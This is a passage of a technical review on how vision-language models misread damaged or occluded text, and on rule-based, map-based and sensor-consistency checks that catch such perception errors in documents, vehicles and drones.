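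Shuffling some words also led to more errors in the others. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40 percent of words on unaltered pages, but 2.93 percent of the unaltered words on pages with shuffled words. If stains have a similar effect, checking only the stained part of a document would miss many errors.

Other scripts show the same tendency. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, and all five vision-language models strayed further from the printed text than the conventional systems did. The replacement is not always the original word. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR read a clearly printed "Squeaker" as "Square".

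The models lose some of their advantage when there is no context to help them. Inoue (2025), in *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 single Japanese characters. Both were about as accurate as a conventional character-recognition service at 300 pixels per inch, the resolution of an ordinary office scan, but less accurate than it below 150. Inoue suggests using a dedicated character reader for ID numbers and amounts of money, where context doesn't help.

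### The proposed cause inside the network

Liu and colleagues looked for the point at which the wrong word takes over. It is possible to read off a provisional answer at each layer of a language model. For every layer $\ell$, they compared the probability of the wrong piece of text with that of the correct piece:

$$S^{\ell} = \frac{P^{\ell}_{\rm wrong}}{P^{\ell}_{\rm wrong} + P^{\ell}_{\rm correct}}.$$

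They also measured the share of each layer's attention to the picture that went to the area containing the text. Layers that attended more to the text favored the wrong answer less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three sets of questions.

Their remedy requires no retraining. It estimates where the text is, finds the layer that attends to it most, and mixes that layer's internal description $H^{(\ell^*)}$ into that of the final layer $H^{(L)}$:

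$$\hat{H} = 0.9\,H^{(L)} + 0.1\,H^{(\ell^*)}.$$

This took about a third more computing time and raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 50.6, but LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 points. Asking the first two models to re-examine the picture and correct their answers raised their scores by 0.3 points or less. Even the best result is more than 40 points below the human score.

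By contrast, when Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word, the model paid more attention to a shuffled word than to the normal one in most of the layers they examined. Attention did not predict which words the model rewrote, but the similarity between its internal descriptions of the shuffled and normal words did. The model rewrote 8 to 10 percent of shuffled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more, probably because shuffling a long word changes it more.

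The two findings may be compatible, since Liu and colleagues compared layers and Lee and colleagues compared words. But the second finding makes it doubtful that inattention is the general cause. The remedy is not clear evidence for that explanation either, because mixing in a randomly chosen middle layer also reduced the errors somewhat, though it harmed other answers.

### Training a model to leave gaps

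In these experiments the evidence was mostly there to read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, removed some of it. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers located the characters that make up each answer and then blurred or covered some of them. Labels specify what a model should do with each character:

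- It should copy a clear character.
- It should report a damaged character that a person could still recognize, and mark it as damaged.
- It should put a space where a character is unrecognizable.

The score for a piece of text is one minus its error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a stain hides the "t" and "i" of "Beautiful", and the correct answer has a space in place of each. A model that writes "Beautiful" needs two edits in nine characters and scores 0.78, even though it guessed the right word. Penalizing a correct guess makes sense for an ID number, though it would be strange for a novel.

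| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after special training | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

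The scores for clear characters look too low to measure reading alone. GPT-4o scored 22.78 on them, yet it did nearly as well as the specially trained model on an ordinary reading test in the same paper. Most of the untrained models also did better on damaged characters than on clear ones. They probably lost many points for failing to sort the characters into the required categories, which the trained model had practiced. The trained model's 28-point lead over GPT-4o therefore can't be taken as a 28-point reduction in invented text.

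The training had two stages. He and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples that reason about which characters are legible. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and a formula gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for clear characters, damaged characters and the final text. Training makes an answer more likely if it beats the average of its group:

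$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose half of the answers to the "Beautiful" question leave the gap and half fill it in, and only the final text counts. The rewards are 1 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so answers that leave the gap get +1 and answers that fill it in get −1. Even a small penalty for guessing has a strong effect on training because of the division by the standard deviation, as long as some answers in the group leave the gap. If every answer guesses in the same way, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

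Fine-tuning alone brought the average to 52.20, and reinforcement learning added about 6 points. When the reward counted only clear characters, the score for damaged characters was 44.15 instead of 61.34. The training barely changed this model's results on ordinary tests of reading clean text. The damage was simulated in both training and the test, so the gain might be smaller on real coffee stains.

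### Questions that the picture cannot answer

*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models detect flawed questions, such as when a user asks for the sum of two figures on a receipt without knowing that a thumb covers one of them. Its benchmark, VeriOCRBench, has 200 valid questions and 1,600 questions with no valid answer, which are divided equally among eight kinds of flaw. In one kind, something covers the text that the question depends on. Other kinds include blurred text, false statements about the picture and missing information such as a currency.

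Each model answered every question twice, once without any warning and once with an instruction to check first whether the task was possible. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Covered text detected, no warning | Covered text detected, told to check | Valid questions refused, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 83.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.0 | 87.5 | 14.5 |
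| Yi-VL-Plus | 20.5 | 89.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking off | 5.0 | 99.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.5 | 39.5 | 79.5 |

Without a warning, even the best of the 15 models failed to object in about four out of five cases of covered text. Most models detected blurred text more often. GPT-5, for instance, objected to 38.5 percent of questions about it. Blurred text may be easier to detect because it looks wrong, while a cover can leave what looks like an ordinary blank area.

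The instruction to check helped a great deal, but it also made models refuse valid questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions concern covered text. At GPT-5's rates, the model would object to 34 of them and refuse about 90 of the other 950, so nearly three quarters of its refusals would be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused valid questions at twice the rate at which it objected to covered text. Using its refusals as a filter would therefore raise the share of questions about covered text among those it answered.

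A milder instruction, to verify only if needed, cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrongful refusals from 79.5 to 19.5 percent and raised its detection of all flaws from 61.5 to 81.3 percent. The same instruction cut GPT-4o's wrongful refusals from 15.5 to 2.5 percent but lowered its detection from 81.3 to 61.3 percent. An operator would need to test the wording on each model.

When told to check, Gemini 3 Flash objected to 99.0 percent of the questions about covered text but gave the right reason for only 59.5 percent. A user who learns that a thumb is in the way can take another photograph, but may not know to do so after a vague refusal.

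GPT-4o graded the answers and may have been too generous. In a sample of 286 answers, it counted 136 as objections, while human graders counted 101. The true detection rates could therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

### Which documents degrade most

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, compared types of document using a benchmark called OCR-Robust. It has 482 questions about material such as letters, receipts, street scenes and handwriting, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They applied five distortions at three strengths each: two kinds of blur, a warping of the page, a shift between the color channels, and artificial snow.

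Under the worst of the 15 conditions, the 18 systems kept an average of 82.6% of their clean-picture accuracy on documents and scenes, but 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. A likely reason is that prose is highly redundant. A reader can recover a blurred word from its neighbors, but the height of a bar in a chart has to come from the picture.

Accuracy on clean pictures was a poor predictor of accuracy under the worst condition. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 78.2 percent of the chart, table and diagram questions correctly on clean pictures, compared with 71.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Under each model's worst condition, accuracy fell to about 49 percent for Qwen and 62 percent for Gemini.

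Of the five distortions in OCR-Robust, only the snow covers anything, and its flakes are semi-transparent. The color shift caused much of the extra loss on charts and tables. OCR-Robust is therefore good evidence that charts and tables are vulnerable to distortion in general, but it doesn't show how a solid stain would affect them.

### Checks that do not depend on language

A spell-checker would accept "Elizabeth", "MOTEL" and "Square". A second language model asked whether the text looks right would quite possibly accept them too, because it has learned similar expectations. Catching these errors requires a constraint that doesn't depend on which words or numbers are common.

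A check digit is an extra digit that the issuer calculates from the rest of a number. Take the invented number 4725 and the rule behind retail barcodes, which multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3. The sum is 4 + 21 + 2 + 15 = 42. The issuer adds the digit that brings this up to a multiple of ten, which is 8, and prints 47258. Anyone who reads the number can repeat the calculation:

$$d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3 + 3d_4 + d_5 = \text{a multiple of } 10.$$

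If a reader mistakes the 7 for a 1, the sum falls from 50 to 32 and the check fails. The check catches any error in a single digit. Replacing digit $a$ with digit $b$ changes the sum by either $b-a$ or $3(b-a)$. Two different digits differ by 1 to 9, and neither that difference nor three times it is a multiple of ten.

Several wrong digits can offset each other, so that the number still passes the check. If a model invents a whole stretch of the number, about one invention in ten will pass by chance.

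A check digit can also restore one hidden digit. With 4?258, the visible digits contribute 29, and only a 7 in the gap gives a multiple of ten. However, the check can then no longer detect errors in the other digits. If dirt also makes the final 8 look like a 3, the visible digits contribute 24, the gap is filled with a 2, and the result, 42253, passes with two wrong digits. A system that fills gaps this way needs another way to check the remaining digits.

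Sums can similarly check amounts of money. If the invoice in the earlier example lists items at 95.00 and 29.00 with no tax or discount, the total must be 124.00, and a reading of 134.00 fails. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar equations for bank balances, payslips and loans. It also notes that a failed sum doesn't prove a misread, because the document itself may contain the mistake. Such a failure is a false alarm about the reading, though it may still be useful to the accountant.

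How much a sum check catches depends on its rounding tolerance and how it handles missing values. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) allows a difference of 0.5 percent for rounding. That is about 6 on a total of 1,240, so a misreading of 1,246 would pass. The same system skips an equation if any of its fields has no value. This is reasonable because the sum cannot be checked, but it means that a document with missing fields gets less checking than an intact one.

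A sum also can't detect errors that cancel out. *TableVision* (2026) analyzes this for historical tables with printed column totals. If $e_i$ is the error in row $i$ and $e_t$ the error in the total, the check passes whenever

$$\sum_i e_i = e_t.$$

A column still adds up to its total if a transcriber puts figures in the wrong rows, which was the most frequent error of one transcriber in that work. Subtotals help, because moving a figure from one group to another makes two subtotals wrong.

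A registry lookup compares a reading with a list of numbers or names that exist. It misses more errors when more of the possible entries are in use. If an authority has issued 20 million of 100 million possible ID numbers at random, about one random misread in five will match somebody else's number. The same applies to number plates. Checking a number and name together catches many more errors, because a wrong number would usually bring up a name that doesn't match. A lookup by customer number could also settle whether the name on the stained invoice is Elizabeth or Elisabeth.

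These checks work only if the document contains redundancy or someone has kept a separate record. A handwritten dose on a prescription usually has neither a check digit nor a total. If a stain makes 50 mg look like a plausible 30 mg, the pharmacist still has to phone the doctor to confirm the dose.

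## Experiments on checks that use rules, maps and physical knowledge

Street scenes follow rules that people can write down. For example, walls don't move, and cars stand on the ground. A program can store these rules outside the vision model and check each reading against them.

### Looking up a scene in a commonsense database

*Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) proposed machines whose parts check one another. If one part can't account for a neighboring part's behavior, that is a sign that a part, or the communication between parts, has failed.

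For a vision model, the thing to account for is a description of a picture, such as "a wall crossing the street". Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, gives the steps:

1. A parser splits the description into an actor (the wall), an action (crossing), an object (the street) and any further context.
2. The program looks up these words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to find the broad categories they belong to.
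3. It assigns the action to one of a few basic kinds. Crossing is a kind of moving.
4. It applies the rule for that kind. Something can move only if it is alive or if something else propels it.
5. A wall fails both conditions, so the program labels the description unreasonable and prints the reason.

Context can change the result. The monitor normally rejects a tree hitting a car as implausible, but accepts it in a storm, because a storm can move a tree.

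Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, tested the monitor on 100 invented descriptions, half of them unreasonable. It sorted 82 correctly, but they don't report how many of the 18 mistakes were missed errors and how many were false alarms. The monitor caught 64 percent of the unreasonable descriptions if all 18 were missed errors, and it rejected 36 percent of the reasonable ones if all 18 were false alarms. If the mistakes were evenly split, then in a set of 1,000 descriptions with 10 unreasonable ones, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly reject about 178 reasonable ones.

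The monitor also sorted 24 driving plans without a mistake. The plans were all the combinations of four traffic-light states, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so a short list of rules could cover every case.

None of these tests used pictures, so they provide no evidence about occlusion. If a van hid a pedestrian and the vision model reported an empty street, the method would miss the error because the description breaks no rule. Gilpin notes that checking whether a caption fits its picture is much harder than checking whether it is reasonable. A later thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), puts monitors around several parts of a vehicle and adds a program that reconciles their conflicting reports. It tests this program on simulated driving scenarios.

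### Traffic knowledge as default rules

Much everyday knowledge consists of defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". Logic programming languages can express this directly. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) used one of these languages to write 35 driving rules, such as "brake if there is an object ahead in the same lane within stopping distance".

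They also discuss a 35 mph sign misread as 85. They argue that a car in a city should catch this mistake, as a person would, because 85 is too high for the surroundings. Their rule sets the maximum speed to the posted limit or a reasonable speed for that kind of place, whichever is lower, unless the place is an exception.

If a programmer has entered 45 mph as reasonable for city streets, the car would use 45 when it sees the taped sign. That is still 10 mph too fast, but much safer than 85. Like other context checks, the rule can't stop a misread that is plausible for the place, such as 45. But it limits the damage from readings that are too high for the area, without having to determine whether they are wrong.

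Kothawade and colleagues measured their program's speed, but not how many misreads its rules catch. On frames from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, the program averaged between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds per frame, depending on the surroundings. People had labeled these frames by hand, so the program received no misreads from a vision model. They also report that the program decided correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed, but they don't give the number of cases.

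In their view, the decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct. When something covers part of a sign, the input may be wrong.

### Inferring a traffic light from the other cars

Drivers who can't see a traffic light often watch the traffic instead. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, turned this into rules in the logic language Prolog, and Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, developed the system further. Both tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. In words, the main rule is:

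*The light is red for this car if the car is near an intersection and either the first car waiting at the light has stopped, or a group of cars is crossing ahead and this car is not part of the group.*

Suppose a branch hides a red light and the vision model reports that the car may go. The system then works as follows:

- A network combines the pictures from six cameras into a view from above that shows the road and the vehicles.
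- Another network classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, for example turning left or driving straight across the intersection.
- A clustering program looks for vehicles that begin the same movement close together within 20 seconds. Two are enough, and here it finds two cars crossing from the right.
- There is an intersection, a group is crossing it, and this car is not in the group. The rule therefore gives "red".
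- This contradicts the vision model. The system trusts the rule and changes the reading to red.

The rules can also fail. The first car at a green light may be stopped because it has broken down. Just after the light turns green, the last 20 seconds still include cross traffic, and Kimbrell and colleagues leave out the first few frames after such a change when they score the rules on their own. The rules can't be used on an empty road because they depend on other traffic. The positions of the other cars also come from cameras, so mud on a lens could hide both the light and the traffic.

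For each recording, Kimbrell and colleagues report accuracy, the share of red lights found, and the share of "red" outputs that were right. They don't report how often the system called a light red when it wasn't, but this can be calculated from the three figures. The table shows the results as percentages of frames for simulated towns with 100 or 200 other vehicles. It omits one recording whose figures are inconsistent with each other.

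| Recording | Red lights found, vision alone | Red lights found, with rules | Other frames called red, vision alone | Other frames called red, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 14 | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 41 | 73 | 13 | 13 |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 5 | 66 | 9 | 31 |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 5 | 63 | 13 | 56 |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 10 | 84 | 9 | 30 |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 8 | 21 | 8 | 18 |
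| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 12 | 32 | 13 | 13 |

For the first recording, the 2026 paper reports an accuracy of 85.46 percent with the rules, which is impossible given the paper's other two figures. Kimbrell's earlier paper reports 95.47 percent, which is consistent with those figures.

The rules found many more red lights in every recording, but in four of the seven they also produced many more false ones. The figures for Town 3 with 100 vehicles are consistent with a recording of 289 frames, in which the rules recovered 95 red lights and turned 54 correct readings into false reds. Overall accuracy there rose from 41 to 55 percent, but a program that always answered "red" would have scored 56 percent. Such a program would also have beaten the combined system in Town 2 and Town 4 with 100 vehicles.

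The vision model was also unusually poor, missing most of the red lights in every recording. Kimbrell attributes this to bad weather, which was absent from its training pictures. With a better vision model, there would be fewer errors for the rules to correct and more correct readings that they could wrongly change.

A second version of the system seems more promising. It uses the rules only when the vision model's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. By the same arithmetic, it recovered 78 of 110 missed red lights in four recordings, or 71 percent, without increasing the number of false reds. Only 56 frames had no red light, so this is weak evidence about false alarms. The researchers had raised the vision model's uncertainty by adding noise, and a branch might not raise it. If a branch hides the light completely, the model may report no red light with low uncertainty.

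None of the traffic-light tests deliberately hid the light, but some tests of a rule about obstacles did include occlusion. Under this rule, the system infers that something is blocking a lane when several cars change lanes in the same place and there is no intersection to explain it. The vision model alone detected a stopped vehicle in 23 to 93 percent of the frames, depending on how much the traffic hid it, and adding the rule raised detection to 100 percent.

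This score is weak evidence that the rule works, because every frame contained an obstacle and the other cars always changed lanes around it. A program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100 percent. Real drivers also change lanes together to pass a slow truck or reach an exit, and the experiment didn't measure how often the rule would raise a false alarm in those cases.

Another test used animals as obstacles. The vision model had not been trained on animals and never detected them. The version that waits for high uncertainty found them in 29 percent of the relevant frames in one town and 33 percent in the other, with no false alarms. These percentages fit 2 of 7 frames and 2 of 6, so they are very imprecise.

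### Checking that a detected car is shaped like a car

The physical properties of objects provide another kind of check. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, started with a detector that estimates a car's position, size and orientation from a single photograph. Their program compares this estimate with measurements from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and calculates a score called an energy:

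$$E = \alpha_0 E_{\rm outline} + \alpha_1 E_{\rm shape} + \alpha_2 E_{\rm height} + \alpha_3 E_{\rm tilt}.$$

Each term is zero or close to it for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The $\alpha$ values are weights.

- The outline term compares the silhouette of a model car with the area that a separate network marks as the car in the photograph.
- The shape term measures how far the lidar points lie from the surface of the model car, whose shape the program can adjust within the range of real cars.
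- The height term is $h^2$, where $h$ is the distance between the bottom of the detected car and the ground.
- The tilt term is $(1-\cos\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the car's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the road.

The program first discards detections with an impossible size, too few lidar points or a high energy for height and tilt. It moves and reshapes the model car to minimize the total energy, then repeats the fit with different weights that force the model car to stand properly on the road. For a real car, this hardly changes how well the shape fits the lidar points, but the fit got worse when the detector had misread a truck as a car. The program rejects a detection if its final energy is above 0.5.

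Vivekanandan and colleagues chose this threshold using a set of detections that were half correct and half wrong. They made the wrong ones by randomly shifting correct boxes, sometimes lifting them off the ground. A detector's natural errors may be less obvious than these. On KITTI, their curves show far better precision with the check than without it, but they don't report the share of real cars it rejected. They do show examples in which motion or lidar noise distorted the measurements and the check rejected a real car.

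The test used KITTI's easy level, which contains only fully visible cars, so it doesn't show what happens with occlusion. The formulas suggest that occlusion would affect the shape and outline terms differently. The shape term averages over the available lidar points, so it doesn't penalize a car for having a hidden half. The outline term does penalize it, because the model car's silhouette is complete while the visible area is only part of the car. A heavily covered car might also have too few lidar points and fail before the fitting starts.

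The fitting is also slow. It took 0.68 seconds per detection on an ordinary processor, so checking ten cars one after another would take almost seven seconds. Vivekanandan and colleagues expect a graphics processor to shorten this considerably.

### Checking for wheels, arms and legs

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, by Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, describes a check that tests a detector's label by looking for the object's parts, much as a person might justify the label "car" by pointing to the wheels and license plate. The check cuts the detected object out of the picture and converts it into a drawing of its edges, which removes color and most effects of lighting. One network scores the drawing for ten parts: wheel, window, headlight, door, license plate, head, arm, torso, leg and hand. A second network classifies the object from these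 ten scores alone. If its answer differs from the detector's, the check raises an alarm.

The experiments tested the check on two detectors, YOLOv5 and SqueezeDet. A detection counted as an error if its box overlapped too little with any real object of the predicted class.

| Detector and pictures | Object | Errors caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | Person | 4% | 31% |
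| YOLOv5, COCO | Car | 12% | 44% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Pedestrian | 1% | 83% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Car | 7% | 96% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after further training | Pedestrian | 95% | 72% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after further training | Car | 56% | 81% |

Without further training, the check missed most errors. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, more than two thirds of the detections of people that it flagged were correct. Some of the errors it missed may not have been the detector's mistakes, though. Keser and colleagues looked at more than 50 objects that the detector had apparently invented and the check had accepted, and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate labels in COCO.

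Further training made the check much more useful. The researchers labeled SqueezeDet's detections in about 3,700 pictures as right or wrong and trained the check on them. This tuned the check to one detector, so it may need new training when that detector changes. The study doesn't give the false alarm rate, which is different from the figures in the last column.

The COCO test is the only one of these experiments that used real photographs with partly hidden objects, and occlusion caused problems there. The boxes in COCO and KITTI enclose only the visible part of an object. A box around the front half of a car is therefore correct if a tree hides the rear half, but too small if the rear half is visible. The check uses only the image inside the box, which can look the same in both cases. Keser and colleagues suggest including a margin around the box so that the tree is also in the image being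 checked.

This kind of check also can't find an object that the detector missed. Keser (2023) points out in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that the check starts only when the detector reports something. The same applies to the check on a car's shape, but the rule about lane changes can find a missed obstacle because it starts with the behavior of other cars.

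### Comparing a drone's view with a map

In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed two map-based checks for drones. They have not yet tested either one numerically.

The first check is for things that stay in place, such as buildings and streets. A vision model assigns each pixel of the drone's picture to a category. Satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 5 meters, so the program slides the picture across the nearby map to find the best match. It then gives each pixel a plausibility of 0 if its category doesn't match the map. If it does match, the value is close to 1 in the middle of an object and falls towards 0 at its edges, where vision models make more mistakes.

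The second check is for people and vehicles, which aren't on the map. It uses a table of how likely each kind of object is to be near each kind of place. For example, a person might get 10 percent on a roof and 80 percent on a pavement. If a detected object $o$ has $n$ relevant map features within, say, 3 meters, its plausibility is the average of their table values $R_i$:

$$\mathrm{Pl}(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i.$$

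A person at the edge of a roof, with a pavement just below, would get (0.10 + 0.80)/2 = 0.45. The average therefore depends on what else is nearby.

Schmidt and colleagues want this value to replace the detector's confidence score, because such scores are often too high. But the value is only a prior and leaves out the evidence in the picture, so a sharp picture of a roofer gets the same 10 percent as a blurred chimney that the detector mistook for a person. Combining the two values would avoid this if the detector's score were calibrated first.

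An outdated map causes a similar problem. Schmidt and colleagues mention rivers that change shape after heavy rain and buildings under reconstruction, and they want the drone to detect such changes in flight. But a correct reading of a changed place disagrees with the map and gets a plausibility of 0, so the check can't distinguish a flooded field from one that the vision model misread as water.

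Occlusion could make the camera disagree with even a perfect map. Where trees cover a street, the camera shows leaves while the map shows a street, and both are correct. The proposal does not discuss this case. Recording tree cover on the map would help explain some of these disagreements, though the cover changes with the seasons.

### Who writes the rules

In most of these systems, the researchers wrote the rules themselves. Gilpin took the rules about actions from a 1972 theory of language and the driving rules from a local handbook. Kothawade and colleagues used driving manuals, recordings and their own experience. Schmidt and colleagues set the likelihoods for people and vehicles by hand. They call these values somewhat arbitrary and plan to base them on data.

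Engineers can read handwritten rules, correct one without retraining a network, and see which one caused an alarm. Such rules also make it easier to adapt a system to local law. Gilpin gives the example of turning right at a red light, which is legal in Massachusetts but banned at most intersections in greater Boston. A statewide driving rule would be wrong in much of Boston, and someone has to notice this and write the exception.

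The check by Keser and colleagues learned from labeled pictures, so people didn't have to write a definition of a wheel, but they still chose the ten parts. Several of those parts may be hidden when a long coat covers a pedestrian's arms and legs, or when a pedestrian is behind a parked car.

### Rare events and cautious responses

Rules describe what usually happens, so they tend to reject real but unusual events. Suppose a car lies on its roof in the road and the detector reports its orientation correctly. Its vertical axis points straight down, so $\cos\theta = -1$ and the tilt term is $(1+1)^2 = 4$, far above the threshold of 0.5. The check would reject this correct detection, even though the driver urgently needs to avoid the car.

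Exceptions to the rules can help with foreseen events. Kothawade and colleagues' language makes them easy to add, but each exception also makes the program accept some misreads. If it accepts overturned cars, it must also accept an upright car that the detector wrongly reads as overturned, unless the lidar points show the difference.

One reply to this objection is that a system doesn't have to discard a reading that fails a check. Keser and colleagues note that it can instead correct the reading, examine it again or pass a warning to later stages. Kimbrell and colleagues suggest similar alternatives to their automatic override, and in the drone proposal the system sends its plausibility values to the route-planning program. A system that discards its detection of the overturned car may drive into the car, while one that slows down and takes more pictures loses a few seconds if the detection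 was false.

This reply is convincing when the cautious action is easy and safe. A drone can usually fly around a roof where there may be a person. For a car in traffic, Vivekanandan and colleagues warn that braking for an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. The false alarm rate also matters. In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, the traffic-light system wrongly indicated a red light in more than half of the frames that had none, so a car that slowed down each time would slow down at many green lights. Checking the light with another camera would be less disruptive than braking, but it only helps if that camera can see past the branch.

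## Experiments on checks that compare moments, sensors and models

When two readings of the same scene contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even if both look ordinary. Most rule-based checks would accept a reading that shows an empty road, because an empty road breaks no rule. A consistency check can reject that reading if the lidar has just detected a pedestrian there, but it can't catch a mistake that both readings share.

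### Objects that vanish between frames

A detector that processes each video frame separately may miss a car in one frame and detect it again in the next, although real cars don't vanish and reappear that quickly. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes how programmers can turn such observations into short functions called model assertions. One assertion allows an object to appear or disappear at most once within $T$ seconds.

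Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 meters per second past a parked van 5 meters long, which hides her for 3.6 seconds. The times below are invented, and $T$ is 1 second.

| Time | Pedestrian | Detector's reading | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | In the open | Pedestrian | No alarm |
| 1.0 s | In the open | Nothing | No alarm |
| 1.4 s | In the open | Pedestrian | Alarm: two changes in 0.4 s |
| 3.0 s | Goes behind the van | Nothing | No alarm |
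| 6.6 s | Comes out | Pedestrian | No alarm: changes 3.6 s apart |

The alarm at 1.4 seconds is correct, but it comes after the detector has found her again. That is early enough to correct a recording, and Kang and colleagues use such alarms to produce better training data, but it is less useful to a car that should have braked at 1.0 seconds.

With $T$ set to 5 seconds, the check would also raise an alarm when she comes out from behind the van. This is a false alarm if the detector only has to report visible people, but if it has to report everyone on the street, it did miss her for 3.6 seconds. The check can only detect this gap if the software recognizes her as the same person rather than treating her as a new pedestrian.

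Kang and colleagues inspected 50 alarms from each of their assertions. The detector had made an error in 96 percent of the alarms about flickering vehicles, 88 percent of those about vehicles that appeared too briefly, and 98 percent of those about disagreement between camera and lidar. These figures don't measure the share of errors the assertions caught. Some of the errors had confidence scores near the 94th percentile of all detections, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

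*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that also looks for objects that change class. Ordinary tracking software links only objects with the same label, so when a detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker registers one vehicle leaving and another arriving. This monitor links objects by position first, then compares their labels. In dense traffic this could link the wrong vehicles, so the monitor links each object to several nearby ones and raises an alarm only if none of them has the old label. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor can miss a real change of label when another car is close by.

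For lost objects, the monitor divides the picture into regions and records where objects of each class disappeared in the training videos. A truck that vanishes outside the regions recorded for trucks triggers an alarm. If trucks in those videos often drove behind a building on the left, the monitor will raise no alarm when a truck is lost there, even if the detector is at fault. On KITTI, the monitors ran at about 20 frames per second and filtered out problematic detections with a success rate of 84 percent, a figure that doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

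### Lidar returns and motion history

Comparing frames can't reveal an error that stays the same. If a detector places a cyclist 2 meters too far to the left in every frame, the cyclist's detected motion still looks plausible. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined a check of motion history with a check against lidar.

The lidar check divides the ground around the car into cells half a meter wide. Each lidar return from an obstacle raises the probability that its cell is occupied. If the main system reports an object where no cell is occupied, the object is probably not there. If a cell is occupied but no reported object covers it, the main system has probably missed something.

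The history check predicts where each object should be next. For an object moving in a straight line, the prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{t+\delta t} = x_t + v_t\,\delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_t\,\delta t^2, \qquad a_t = \frac{v_{t+\delta t}-v_t}{\delta t}.$$

The check raises an alarm if the next measured position is too far from the prediction, or if the acceleration or rate of turning is physically unrealistic. Suppose a car's reported speed jumps from 10 to 13 m/s within a tenth of a second. That implies an acceleration of 30 m/s², far above the limit of 7 m/s² even after allowing for measurement error. If the reported speed is 13 m/s the whole time but the true speed is 10 m/s, the implied acceleration is zero and the predicted position is only 0.3 meters off, which could be noise.

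Buerkle and colleagues added errors to correct lists of objects from a simulator. The table shows roughly how large an error had to be for reliable detection.

| Error | Lidar check | History check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error in position | 0.7 m | Not detected |
| Occasional error in position | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant error in speed | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Occasional error in speed | Not detected | 2 m/s |

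The monitor was meant to detect position errors of 1 meter and speed errors of 3 m/s. It met both targets except for constant speed errors, so it could miss a car whose speed always reads 20 km/h too low.

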